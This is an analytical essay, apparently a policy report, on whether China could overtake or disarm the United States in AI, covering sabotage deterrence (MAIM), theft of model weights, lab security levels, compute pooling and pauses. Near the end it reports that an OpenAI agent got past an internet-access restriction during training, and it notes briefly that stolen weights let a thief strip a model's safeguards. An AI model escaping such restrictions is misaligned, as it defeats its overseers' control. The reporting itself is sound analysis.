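AI could shorten that by speeding up science. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. This is an illustration, not a forecast. It could happen, for example, through materials that superconduct at higher temperatures,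 which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for such materials but have not confirmed a breakthrough.

Pruet and colleagues also ask whether a country with ten times its rival's AI compute would make discoveries decisively faster. The United States has roughly that advantage over China, and nobody knows the answer.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast AI take-off could change their conclusion. They think the outcome depends on whether AI threatens an arsenal faster than its owner can adapt. New satellites and seabed sensors would give a rival some warning, but better analysis of existing data might not. Even so, armed forces take time to test new technology and change their plans. A president would also have to risk the country's cities on an untested claim that the AI had found every weapon.

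Even if deterrence survives, it can become more dangerous. A country that fears for its arsenal may build more weapons, or let lower-ranking officers launch them, which makes accidents more likely.

### The sabotage argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would wait to find out whether its deterrent had survived. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that seems close to sole control of superintelligence, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and then by bombing. Each side knows this and so has reason to hold back from seeking sole control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

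*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that rivals would fear a country with the only superhuman AI scientists. That country could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and its rivals could not rely on its promises. It might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. The paper adds that AI projects are easy to damage, because large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, laboratories have weak security, and a few suppliers make the best chips.

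Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, comes before the harm, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They are answering *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, in which Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or identify an attacker. Losing a data centre would delay a project even if the victim never learned who was responsible.

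To deter a rival by threatening sabotage, a state has to know how far the rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. American companies already use their best models privately for months before release, so China would need good spies to know how advanced those models are. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They hope the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. It might, but until those inspections exist, states would be guessing at their rivals' progress.

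Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage if a rival hands AI research over entirely to AI systems. David Abecassis objects that such research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that vague red lines can still work, since nobody has tested exactly how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response.

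Their argument depends on AI progressing fast enough for a country only months ahead to become dominant, but slowly enough for its rivals to notice and act. A take-off lasting several months to a year could fit. If it took a few weeks, sabotage would probably come too late, and if it took five years, rivals might not need it.

Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project risks escalation, since a state might attack too early because its intelligence was wrong. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, since a country that stops its project loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the real aggression, and that sabotage would at least slow a determined rival and make it spend money on protection. However,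 better protection could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only missile attacks would be left as a threat.

Any sabotage plan, including MAIM, assumes a stage of AI progress that others can detect and stop before AI surpasses humans. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, notes this assumption in an earlier proposal by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a "rogue datacenter". Once a state has finished a model and copied its weights to several places, destroying one data centre achieves much less.

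Other RAND researchers would rather make an attack less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on Cold War efforts to protect missiles and calls for AI industries that can survive an attack and keep operating.

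Pruet and colleagues show, for two countries with one permanently behind, that the incentive to attack depends on how suddenly an AI lead becomes dangerous. If AI improves gradually, the weaker country has little to gain from attacking. If a decisive advantage could appear abruptly, it may prefer attacking early to waiting. Sabotage is therefore most likely in a very fast take-off, which is also where nuclear deterrence is weakest.

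### If the United States leads

China's chip shortage does not stop it from hiding missiles. Decoys, nets, more trucks and more silos require money and factories, and China has plenty of both. By Pimpale's reasoning, though, China could pay more for each new missile than the United States pays to counter it.

China could also try to slow the American project. A disruption as long as the American lead, about seven to nine months, might let China catch up, but China would have to disrupt several large companies at once. Blocking chip shipments from Taiwan would hurt all of them, since they rely heavily on TSMC. However, it could start a war, and American data centres would still have the chips already installed.

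Sabotage can also help the leader, which will probably have better hackers and defences. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mutual only if each side can still damage the other's project.

### If China leads or catches up late

The United States would be harder to disarm than China. It has a larger arsenal, and its submarines sail straight into the open Atlantic and Pacific, while Soviet submarines had to pass through narrow gaps where the US Navy could often track them. To find American submarines, China would have to research detection methods with far less compute for its AI scientists than the United States has, then build the sensors and satellites.

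Washington could also slow China by milder means than bombing, such as refusing licences for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China caught up only after American companies had built comparable AI, the United States could use that AI to protect its networks and submarines too.

### Does second place mean losing?

The country that comes second in AI loses only if the leader can disarm it before it adapts. At the present pace that looks unlikely, because the American lead is less than a year and the slowest parts of a disarming strike would probably not be ready until the mid-2030s or later. A very fast take-off or a decade-long lead could change this.

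A secure second-strike capability means China could survive losing the race to decisive AI and keep trying to catch up, but it would not help China dominate anyone. China would have to deal with American nuclear-armed submarines whether it won or lost that race.

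## Could China overtake by stealing models or research?

A country behind in AI could copy what the leader has built. American companies have three things worth stealing: the weights of their finished models, the methods and code used to make those models, and the designs of the chips the models run on. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, copies some of that model's skills, while stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model, including skills that the public version refuses to use.

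### What each theft is worth

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things a thief needs to run a stolen model: compute for inference and the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and can turn off the model's safeguards. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers produced adapted versions within weeks, according to an article by an Army researcher for West Point's Modern War Institute.

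Stolen weights lose their value quickly because the frontier keeps moving. If a Chinese lab stole the best American model on the day of its release, after about seven months that model would be no better than the ones China would have made anyway. An unreleased model would stay useful for about nine months. If the lab stole the latest model every six months and could use each one immediately, its average lag would fall to three months, but theft alone could not put it ahead.

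Stolen methods can stay useful for longer than stolen weights. In a second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain that weights provide a capability at once, while a method gives a "generative advantage" that the thief can use in one model after another. Their example is training models on human ratings of their answers. Anyone who stole this method before it was published could have used it to improve every chatbot they built afterwards. Some methods give an advantage for years, but others do so for only weeks because other laboratories soon find them too.

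Under the lag formula in the efficiency section, learning every American method a year late adds about four months to a Chinese laboratory's lag. Perfect espionage would therefore shorten the lag by about that much for as long as it continued. The measured seven-month lag may already reflect some of that gain, since it includes the effect of any undetected theft.

Chip designs are probably the least useful thing for China to steal. American companies design their chips for TSMC's factories and for fast memory, and China doesn't have enough of either. Chinese designers could still learn from the designs, and stealing the software that makes thousands of chips work together could help Huawei with one of its main weaknesses.

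| Stolen item | What the thief gains | What the thief still needs | How long it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of one model | the model itself, without safeguards | chips to run it | seven to nine months at today's lag |
| Methods and code | better models of its own | chips, data and skilled engineers | weeks to years |
| Chip designs | ideas for its own chips | advanced factories and memory | perhaps a few years (a guess) |

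### How secure are the laboratories?

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | organised cybercriminals and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
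| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A state about to lose the race to decisive AI would presumably make stealing the leading model a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant security level. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that a company would need government help to reach it. The company would have to keep the model's weights on a completely isolated network whenever the model was not serving customers. The experts disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The first revision of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in May 2026.

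*Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter Attack Surface AI, puts the leading companies at about SL3 in 2026. This is an outsider's judgement, but it fits the companies' own statements. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and says it cannot guarantee any particular level of protection against future ones. An earlier version of its policy explicitly left out state programmes that target the company, according to AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the laboratories' safety policies. AI Lab Watch also found that Google DeepMind planned to reach SL4 only when AI could do AI research almost without people, and even that was a recommendation.

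Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but the blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has not clearly committed itself to meeting it. Outsiders also have trouble checking these claims. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

Timing may be a bigger problem than the current level of security. In its May 2026 goals, Anthropic gave itself until July 2027 to make most of a long list of security improvements, but thought its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It also doubted that isolated networks, which SL5 requires, were feasible within one to two years. If AI advances that fast and isolated networks take that long, the first AI able to automate AI research will exist before its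 developer can keep a determined state from stealing it.

AI laboratories have had security failures, but no known failure has given a foreign state the weights of a leading American model. Attack Surface AI reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. The group could use the model but, as far as the report shows, did not obtain its weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology.

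Methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers. Researchers carry methods in their heads and discuss them at work, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak in a conversation at a party. To protect its methods, a company would have to limit what its researchers know about one another's work and, at the highest levels of security, restrict their travel and communication, which would slow its research.

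### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of chip and data-centre technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In 2023 he founded a company in China. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company wrote that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

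In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions for lack of evidence (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), so the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, written the day after the verdict, is out of date. Ding received a sentence of one day less than a year in September, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

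The case shows that an employee could copy sensitive files for almost a year, but not that Beijing directed him or that any Chinese laboratory benefited. The August ruling called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Investigators are more likely to catch feeble thieves than capable ones, so the case is a poor guide to what a state could do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public never hears about the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they know of.

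### A tenth of the copies

If China stole the best American model tomorrow and ran it on all the chips it could spare, it could run only about a tenth as many copies as America, because it has about a tenth of the inference compute. The theft would close the capability gap for a few months but would not change the gap in scale.

A single American company owns only part of America's computing power, so China as a whole could perhaps run as many copies of a stolen model as the company it stole from. To do that, Beijing would have to pool chips now spread across many companies and divert them from other uses.

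The November rule on rented chips makes this harder because it also covers large inference deployments. ChinaTalk asks whether the lost compute will lead Chinese laboratories to try harder to steal weights and methods. The rule gives them more reason to steal, but it also leaves them with fewer chips to use what they steal.

### Where a few copies are enough

Hacking is the clearest example of work that needs few copies of a model. Nobody outside the American companies knows how large their models are, but suppose a stolen one were the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so one server could hold the model and work on many tasks at once. Smugglers have allegedly sent dozens of such servers to China.

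Extra copies add little against a single target. If each attempt to break into a network had a 10% chance of success, and the attempts were independent:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | almost exactly 100% |

A state that could run a hundred attempts would do almost as well as one that could run a thousand. Stealing an American model would also give China skills that distillation probably does not, such as attacking Chrome, which Kimi K3 failed to do in the British and American tests. A stolen model without its safeguards would presumably perform as well as the original.

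However, the victim has usually had the model for longer, and could have used it to find and repair flaws in its own software. Defenders must also protect thousands of networks while an attacker can choose one, so ten times as many copies of the model would help the defender a great deal. A stolen model would be most dangerous to organisations that are slow to repair their software.

The case is less clear for research ideas. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and each copy of a model proposes one. The best of 100 ideas would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. In a field where one excellent idea matters most and ideas are easy to test, such as parts of mathematics, China would lose much less than nine-tenths of the benefit by having a tenth as many copies. But AI research advances through many separate improvements,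 and a laboratory has to test them in experiments that need the same scarce chips.

### Stealing an automated researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for better security in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He thought leaked methods were a more urgent problem at the time than stolen weights, which would matter most later. In his view, the methods could be worth as much to China as a cluster ten or more times larger. He worried most that China would steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion and immediately start its own, even if it had been far behind.

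His claim about methods is sound, but it applies only to the part of the American lead that comes from secrets. Even if China stole every method, it would still have only a tenth of the compute.

Theft of an automated researcher is a harder case. Under the mild compute bottleneck from the section on automated research, the leader's progress speeds up sixfold, and that of a rival with a tenth of the chips speeds up 2.2-fold. If the theft makes the two level on the day both start using the automated researcher, then after three months the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the thief has made not quite seven. The thief needs about eight months to make 18 months of progress, so it is again five months behind.

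China could erase the lag by stealing again, if it still had access. The bigger danger to the United States is losing the time to be cautious. A leader seven months ahead can pause for a few months to check that its AI is safe and still be in front, but one whose model has just leaked would fall behind almost as soon as it paused. Aschenbrenner valued the lead partly for this reason.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its leading laboratory is about six months behind an American company called OpenBrain. In early 2027 Chinese agents steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which is already speeding up the company's research. By the autumn the Chinese laboratory is two months behind.

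In the scenario, China steals a model from OpenBrain and Beijing merges its laboratories' efforts, but even with both advantages China never takes the lead. OpenBrain keeps improving the stolen model's successors, and by September it is making about a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI methods every week, or almost nine years' worth in two months. The scenario shows that people who expected very fast progress, and expected the weights to leak, still did not think theft would put China ahead, though it is not evidence that a real theft would turn out this way.

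### What the Soviet Union gained from atomic spies

Stolen research helped the Soviet Union end the American nuclear monopoly. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and other spies gave Moscow detailed information about the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had ideas of their own, but their government wanted a design that was known to work, so the bomb they tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American one.

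Most historians estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb program one to three years. It could not save more because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew much of the design legitimately, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union.

Stealing atomic secrets did not make the Soviet Union as strong as the United States, which already had well over a hundred bombs in 1949. The Soviet stockpile did not surpass the American one until the late 1970s. But a shorter lag can matter even if the leader stays ahead. By ending the American monopoly early, the Soviet Union left Washington less time to use it.

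The Soviet Union did pass the United States in some areas. In 1951 it tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, though American designers had also made progress. In August 1957 it successfully tested an intercontinental missile, more than a year before an American one flew its full range. That missile came from a large Soviet rocket programme, which had also learned from captured German technology, and not from the atomic secrets. The Soviet Union got ahead where it had plenty of engineers, factories and money of its own.

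Stealing a model's weights would save China more work than stealing the atomic bomb design saved the Soviet Union. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories for uranium and plutonium, and the Soviet Union still had to build its own. A model's weights already contain the results of its training, so China could skip the training and run copies wherever it has chips. But a stolen model, unlike a bomb, is out of date within a year.

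The Modern War Institute article argues that AI chips are too widely available for governments to control as they have controlled uranium. The physics of nuclear weapons has long been public, yet only nine countries have ever built them, which the article attributes to the difficulty of getting the materials. Smuggling and rented chips support the article's view. But the controls can limit what a thief can do without stopping every chip, and American companies still have eight to ten times as much compute.

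A Chinese laboratory would have its best chance of overtaking an American company just after stealing its model, when it could combine that model with its own unpublished methods, which the American company would not have. If further training added two months' worth of improvement, the Chinese laboratory would be two months ahead at that point. The American company, with far more chips, would probably catch up within two months unless China used its lead to disable the American project.

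## Could a later, better-timed push succeed?

As a follower, China could hold back while the United States spends, then concentrate its chips on one effort when conditions favour it. That moment might come once Beijing has gathered its scattered chips, the decisive step is in sight, Chinese factories have caught up, or American companies have slowed down.

### Pooling the country's chips

The best argument for pooling is that American compute is divided too. Call the compute of the five largest American owners 100 units. By the estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 12 of those units, Google DeepMind 11, Anthropic 9, Meta's laboratory 7 and SpaceXAI 4. Cloud customers and the owners' other products used most of the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives OpenAI a larger share, 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips, which would be 14 to 21 units.

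If China has a tenth of America's computing power, a project that used all of China's chips would have 10 units and rank third in the world, just ahead of Anthropic. If the gap is fivefold, the low end of current estimates, the project would have 20 units and might rank first.

Beijing could not take every chip, because banks, shops, hospitals and the police use them too. *AI 2027* describes a more plausible scenario, in which Beijing starts to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and builds a vast data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site holds 40% of China's compute by February 2027 and 70% by the end of that year. The table compares those shares with an illustrative case in which a single company has a fifth of Chinese compute.

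| Share of Chinese compute in one project | Units, if the US has ten times as much | Units, if the US has five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | 8 |
| 70% | 7 | 14 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |

At a tenfold gap, the company with 2 units has a sixth of OpenAI's compute, which puts it about eight and a half months behind by the lag formula in the efficiency section. A project with 4 units would be about five months behind, and one with all 10 would be less than a month behind. Pooling is therefore the quickest way for China to reduce its disadvantage against any single American company without obtaining more chips. Pooling would not put China ahead unless the gap is near the low estimate, and Washington could respond by pooling American compute, which would restore the full tenfold gap.

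Beijing has begun to connect its data centres. In October 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for a national computing network. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* translates an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie from the party's main theoretical journal. Liu argues that China cannot copy the West's reliance on better chips and should link scattered centres into "one immense supercomputer". He reports Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site.

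The Chinese government may fund a later push. According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, officials are drafting a five-year plan in which state telecoms companies would run most of the new data centres and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The network would be complete by 2028. The plan would cost about $59 billion a year, a twelfth of what the largest American companies intend to spend in 2026. That comparison leaves out private Chinese spending, and Chinese data centres cost less to build.

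So far, very little of this compute can be scheduled centrally. A national platform could schedule 110,000 petaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7% of China's total AI compute of 1.59 million petaflops. Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) reports that a newer hub in Zhengzhou offers more than 100,000 AI chips. But the hub rents them to users across the country rather than dedicating them to one project.

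That difference in purpose is the most serious objection to the pooling argument. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. The State Council wants AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, targets that Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls vague. An official research centre expects 85% of China's AI compute to be running finished models by 2030, according to 24 Chasa. If only the other 15% were available for a pooled project, the 10 units in the example would shrink to 1.5. Beijing could change its mind, and chips that serve customers can also generate practice data for training, but a large pool would require Beijing to give up much of its current policy.

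Incompatible chips would also reduce the value of a pool. China has several generations of Nvidia chips, as well as chips from Huawei and smaller designers. They need different software, and a training run that mixes fast and slow chips tends to run at the speed of the slow ones unless engineers divide the work very carefully. A project could avoid this by giving each kind of chip a separate job, such as pre-training on Nvidia and serving customers on Huawei, but its largest run could then use only part of the pool. Networks are another limit. Liu writes that on traditional networks, losing more than 0.5% of data packets halves transmission efficiency, and losing more than 1% cuts it almost to zero.

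Concentrating the chips early is easier than moving them later. In 2025 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* calculated that Huawei had parts for about 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips. Combined in a single training system, those chips would have matched the data centre in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI was due to fill by summer 2026. The commenter thought it much more likely that Huawei would sell the chips piecemeal, and 910Cs did go to many buyers.

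Pooling also takes time. In *AI 2027*, 40% of the compute is at one site about eight months after the decision, and the leading researchers take about a year to merge into one organisation. If the laboratories lost three months of work to the upheaval, that would cancel most of the gain from pooling 40% of the compute.

Outsiders would probably notice a real attempt, because Beijing would have to direct most new chips to one place (over 80% in *AI 2027*), and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have to ration their AI services or hand over researchers. Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside those companies' own data centres.

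### Waiting for the step that matters

Training a model of a given capability gets cheaper every year. If chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.5 each year, a follower that waited two years could spend about $80 million to train a model that costs $1 billion today.

This helps China less than it would help a poor country with free access to chips, because China is short of chips rather than money. It can save money for later, but leaving chips idle in 2027 would not give it more computing power in 2029. The frontier also moves faster than the price falls. The compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so in two years the leading run will use about 25 times as much as today's.

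Waiting makes more sense as a way to avoid using compute on experiments. OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, according to the estimate in the section on automated research. Suppose an American laboratory divides 100 units of research compute the same way, so its final run gets 10. A Chinese laboratory with only 10 units could put them all into a run of the same size if it already knew which experiments had worked. On these figures, a tenfold shortage would not stop a well-informed follower from matching one decisive model.

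For a later push, a Chinese laboratory would need the training method, which American companies now keep secret. It might get the method through espionage, or piece it together some months later from rumours and published work. Knowing the method also saves less compute than it did when pre-training used most of the compute, because much of the compute now goes into improving the model through many rounds of practice, which a copier would have to repeat.

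Beijing would also need to know which step mattered, and forecasters who work on this full time keep changing their minds. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI companies to have fully automated coding by late 2029. Three months later his median was mid-2028, and his colleague Lifland's had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. This was partly because of new data, but Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of how capable such an AI must be. He now thought it had to reliably finish tasks that take a person one year, rather than three. If experts revise their own recent views of where the threshold lies, Beijing is unlikely to identify it in advance.

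In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders must decide when to steal an American company's model weights. Their hackers think they can do it, but perhaps only once, because the company will then tighten its security. The leaders can take the current model, or wait for a better one and risk losing the chance. They wait, and it works, but the timing is invented, and a real government would not know in advance whether waiting would succeed.

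A follower does not need to predict which advance will be decisive if it can react quickly enough afterwards. Suppose it takes three months to notice that an American laboratory has made a decisive advance, two to gather the chips, two to pre-train a model and three to post-train it. The follower would then have a comparable model after ten months, which is soon enough to prevent domination if the leader needs two years or more to turn its AI into lasting power, but far too late if the take-off lasts weeks. The follower does not come first in either case, so waiting is more useful for avoiding defeat than for winning.

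Waiting would also deprive engineers of practice, which the arithmetic does not account for. They learn to run huge training jobs by running them, and a laboratory that skipped two generations of models would have to make its first attempt at the largest scale when it mattered most. China would do better to keep training moderately large models, as it does now, and delay only the final push, when it would concentrate its chips.

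A Chinese company making a late push would release fewer models and serve fewer customers while its data centres stayed busy. DeepSeek took a small step of this kind in November, when it limited the documents its chatbot reads to free chips for training. But a company short of chips would behave in much the same way, and Moonshot expects a shortage to slow its releases.

### If decisive AI comes after 2030

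Some of the people who think the chip shortage will hold China back over the next several years expect it to end eventually. In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter writing as one of the *AI 2027* forecasters defended their view that China would be significantly behind in 2027, but gave China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in both compute and AI after 2030. The commenter reasoned that by then China might have its own EUV machines, while the United States would be running short of electricity.

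Both parts are plausible. Rhodium Group calls energy supply and transmission the main constraint on AI data centres outside China. It also considers China the only country with a credible path to making nearly all AI technology by itself, whereas American leadership in chips depends on manufacturers in Asia and Europe. Chan thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term.

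Another commenter saw two ways a long contest could go. China might start making its own 5-nanometre and then 3-nanometre chips without falling too far behind in power efficiency. Or it might stay near its present level of chipmaking while American training systems use far more efficient chips and more than 5 gigawatts each, in which case Chinese chips would waste too much electricity to matter. The forecasts for Huawei make the second outcome look more likely until at least 2030, but they offer little evidence about the decade after that.

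The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, assumes that the gap in AI compute between the United States and China will narrow slowly. According to EU 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the group gives the United States 87% of the world's AI compute in 2026 and China 11%, and expects 84% and 16% by the end of the decade. The US lead would shrink from about eightfold to a little over fivefold. EU 2031 finds the 11% plausible because China has about that share in Epoch AI's data when compute is measured by electrical power. Measured by computing speed, China's share in the same data is only about half as large, probably because Chinese companies own older and less efficient chips, so measuring by power overstates China's computing capacity.

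The table extends the AI Futures Project's narrowing beyond 2030 at the same yearly rate. That is an extrapolation and not the group's forecast.

| Year | American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.9 |
| 2030 | 5.3 |
| 2035 | 3.1 |
| 2040 | 1.9 |
| 2046 | 1.0 |

The curve shows how much depends on the date, but it could easily be wrong in either direction. The Institute for Progress expects the gap to widen in 2027, while a Chinese breakthrough in lithography would narrow it much faster than the curve does. Even if China increased its production of compute fivefold every year while American production grew about 3.4-fold, a tenfold gap in production would take nearly six years to close. That scenario is very favourable to China, and the commenter who imagined it called the assumption flawed.

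Forecasts differ on whether advanced AI will arrive while the American computing advantage is still large. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for automated coding are mid-2028 and mid-2030, when the US would still have more than five times China's computing power. One reason they give is that AI has advanced about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, and at that rate companies would automate coding in 2028.

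The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the institute's best forecasters. Both dates come after the curve reaches equality. If those experts are right, today's chip shortage is almost no help in predicting who will be first.

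The two groups forecast different milestones. One forecast automated coding, which comes early, while the panel forecast AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Decisive AI might come between the two, since an AI could be overwhelming at research and hacking before it mastered every office job. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to put more weight on the earlier dates, but the wait could still be long.

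Long timelines improve China's chances of being first more than its chances of dominating. If advanced AI takes until the 2040s because progress is slow, a one-year lead gives a country less of an advantage than it would in a fast take-off, and rivals have more time to copy what the leader does. China could lead in compute by then without that lead being decisive.

Early signs would include a Chinese EUV machine in commercial production, several straight years of growth in China's share of the world's new compute, and finished American data centres that cannot get electricity.

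### If the United States slows down

American companies briefly slowed down in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the practice stage of training, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after one of its agents got past a restriction on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It then reportedly shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

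These pauses had little visible effect on the national lead. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and other American companies kept working while OpenAI stopped. The best Chinese models probably fell further behind over the period of the pauses, from July to late November. A shelved release also leaves Chinese laboratories with one fewer model to distil.

Longer pauses would be different. A leading country can stop to make its AI safe and still be ahead afterwards, but the pause uses up part of its lead:

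lead left = lead − length of pause × follower's pace

If American laboratories with a seven-month lead halted for four months while Chinese laboratories kept advancing as fast as before, the lead would shrink to three months. If the Chinese laboratories slowed to half their usual pace because they had no new American models to follow, five months would remain. Export controls lengthen the lead and therefore the longest possible pause, which is why some people who worry about AI safety support them. Amodei's warning that democracies must not slow down by more than their lead follows from the same arithmetic.

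A company cannot use the national lead over China to pause on its own. In *AI 2027*, the other American companies are three to nine months behind the leader and China is about six months behind, so the leader's nearest rival is American. If the leader stopped for four months, that rival would overtake it well before China could. A pause of useful length therefore needs an agreement among the companies or an order from Washington. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to pace development, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes".

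An agreement with Beijing would protect the American lead better than a pause by the US alone, because both countries would slow down. Rhodium Group thinks fear of powerful hacking models is pushing both governments towards a common framework for controlling access to them. China would have less reason to accept a general slowdown if it thought the US was likely to pause alone.

Pooling and an American pause would reinforce each other. A Chinese project that had cut its lag to five months could catch up during a five-month halt, provided it could keep its pace without American models to copy. The warning sign would be several American companies halting at once for months while Chinese training continues.

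### If Taiwan's factories stop

The United States could also lose its supply of new chips. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In the scenario *AI 2027*, some Communist Party officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. China's own factories are on the mainland, so they could keep making chips if the American supply stopped.

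Invading Taiwan would probably not give China TSMC's output. In the fictional scenario *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, TSMC's engineers destroy their own plant as Chinese forces take the island, and neither side gets its chips. Even an undamaged plant would soon need parts, chemicals and service from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

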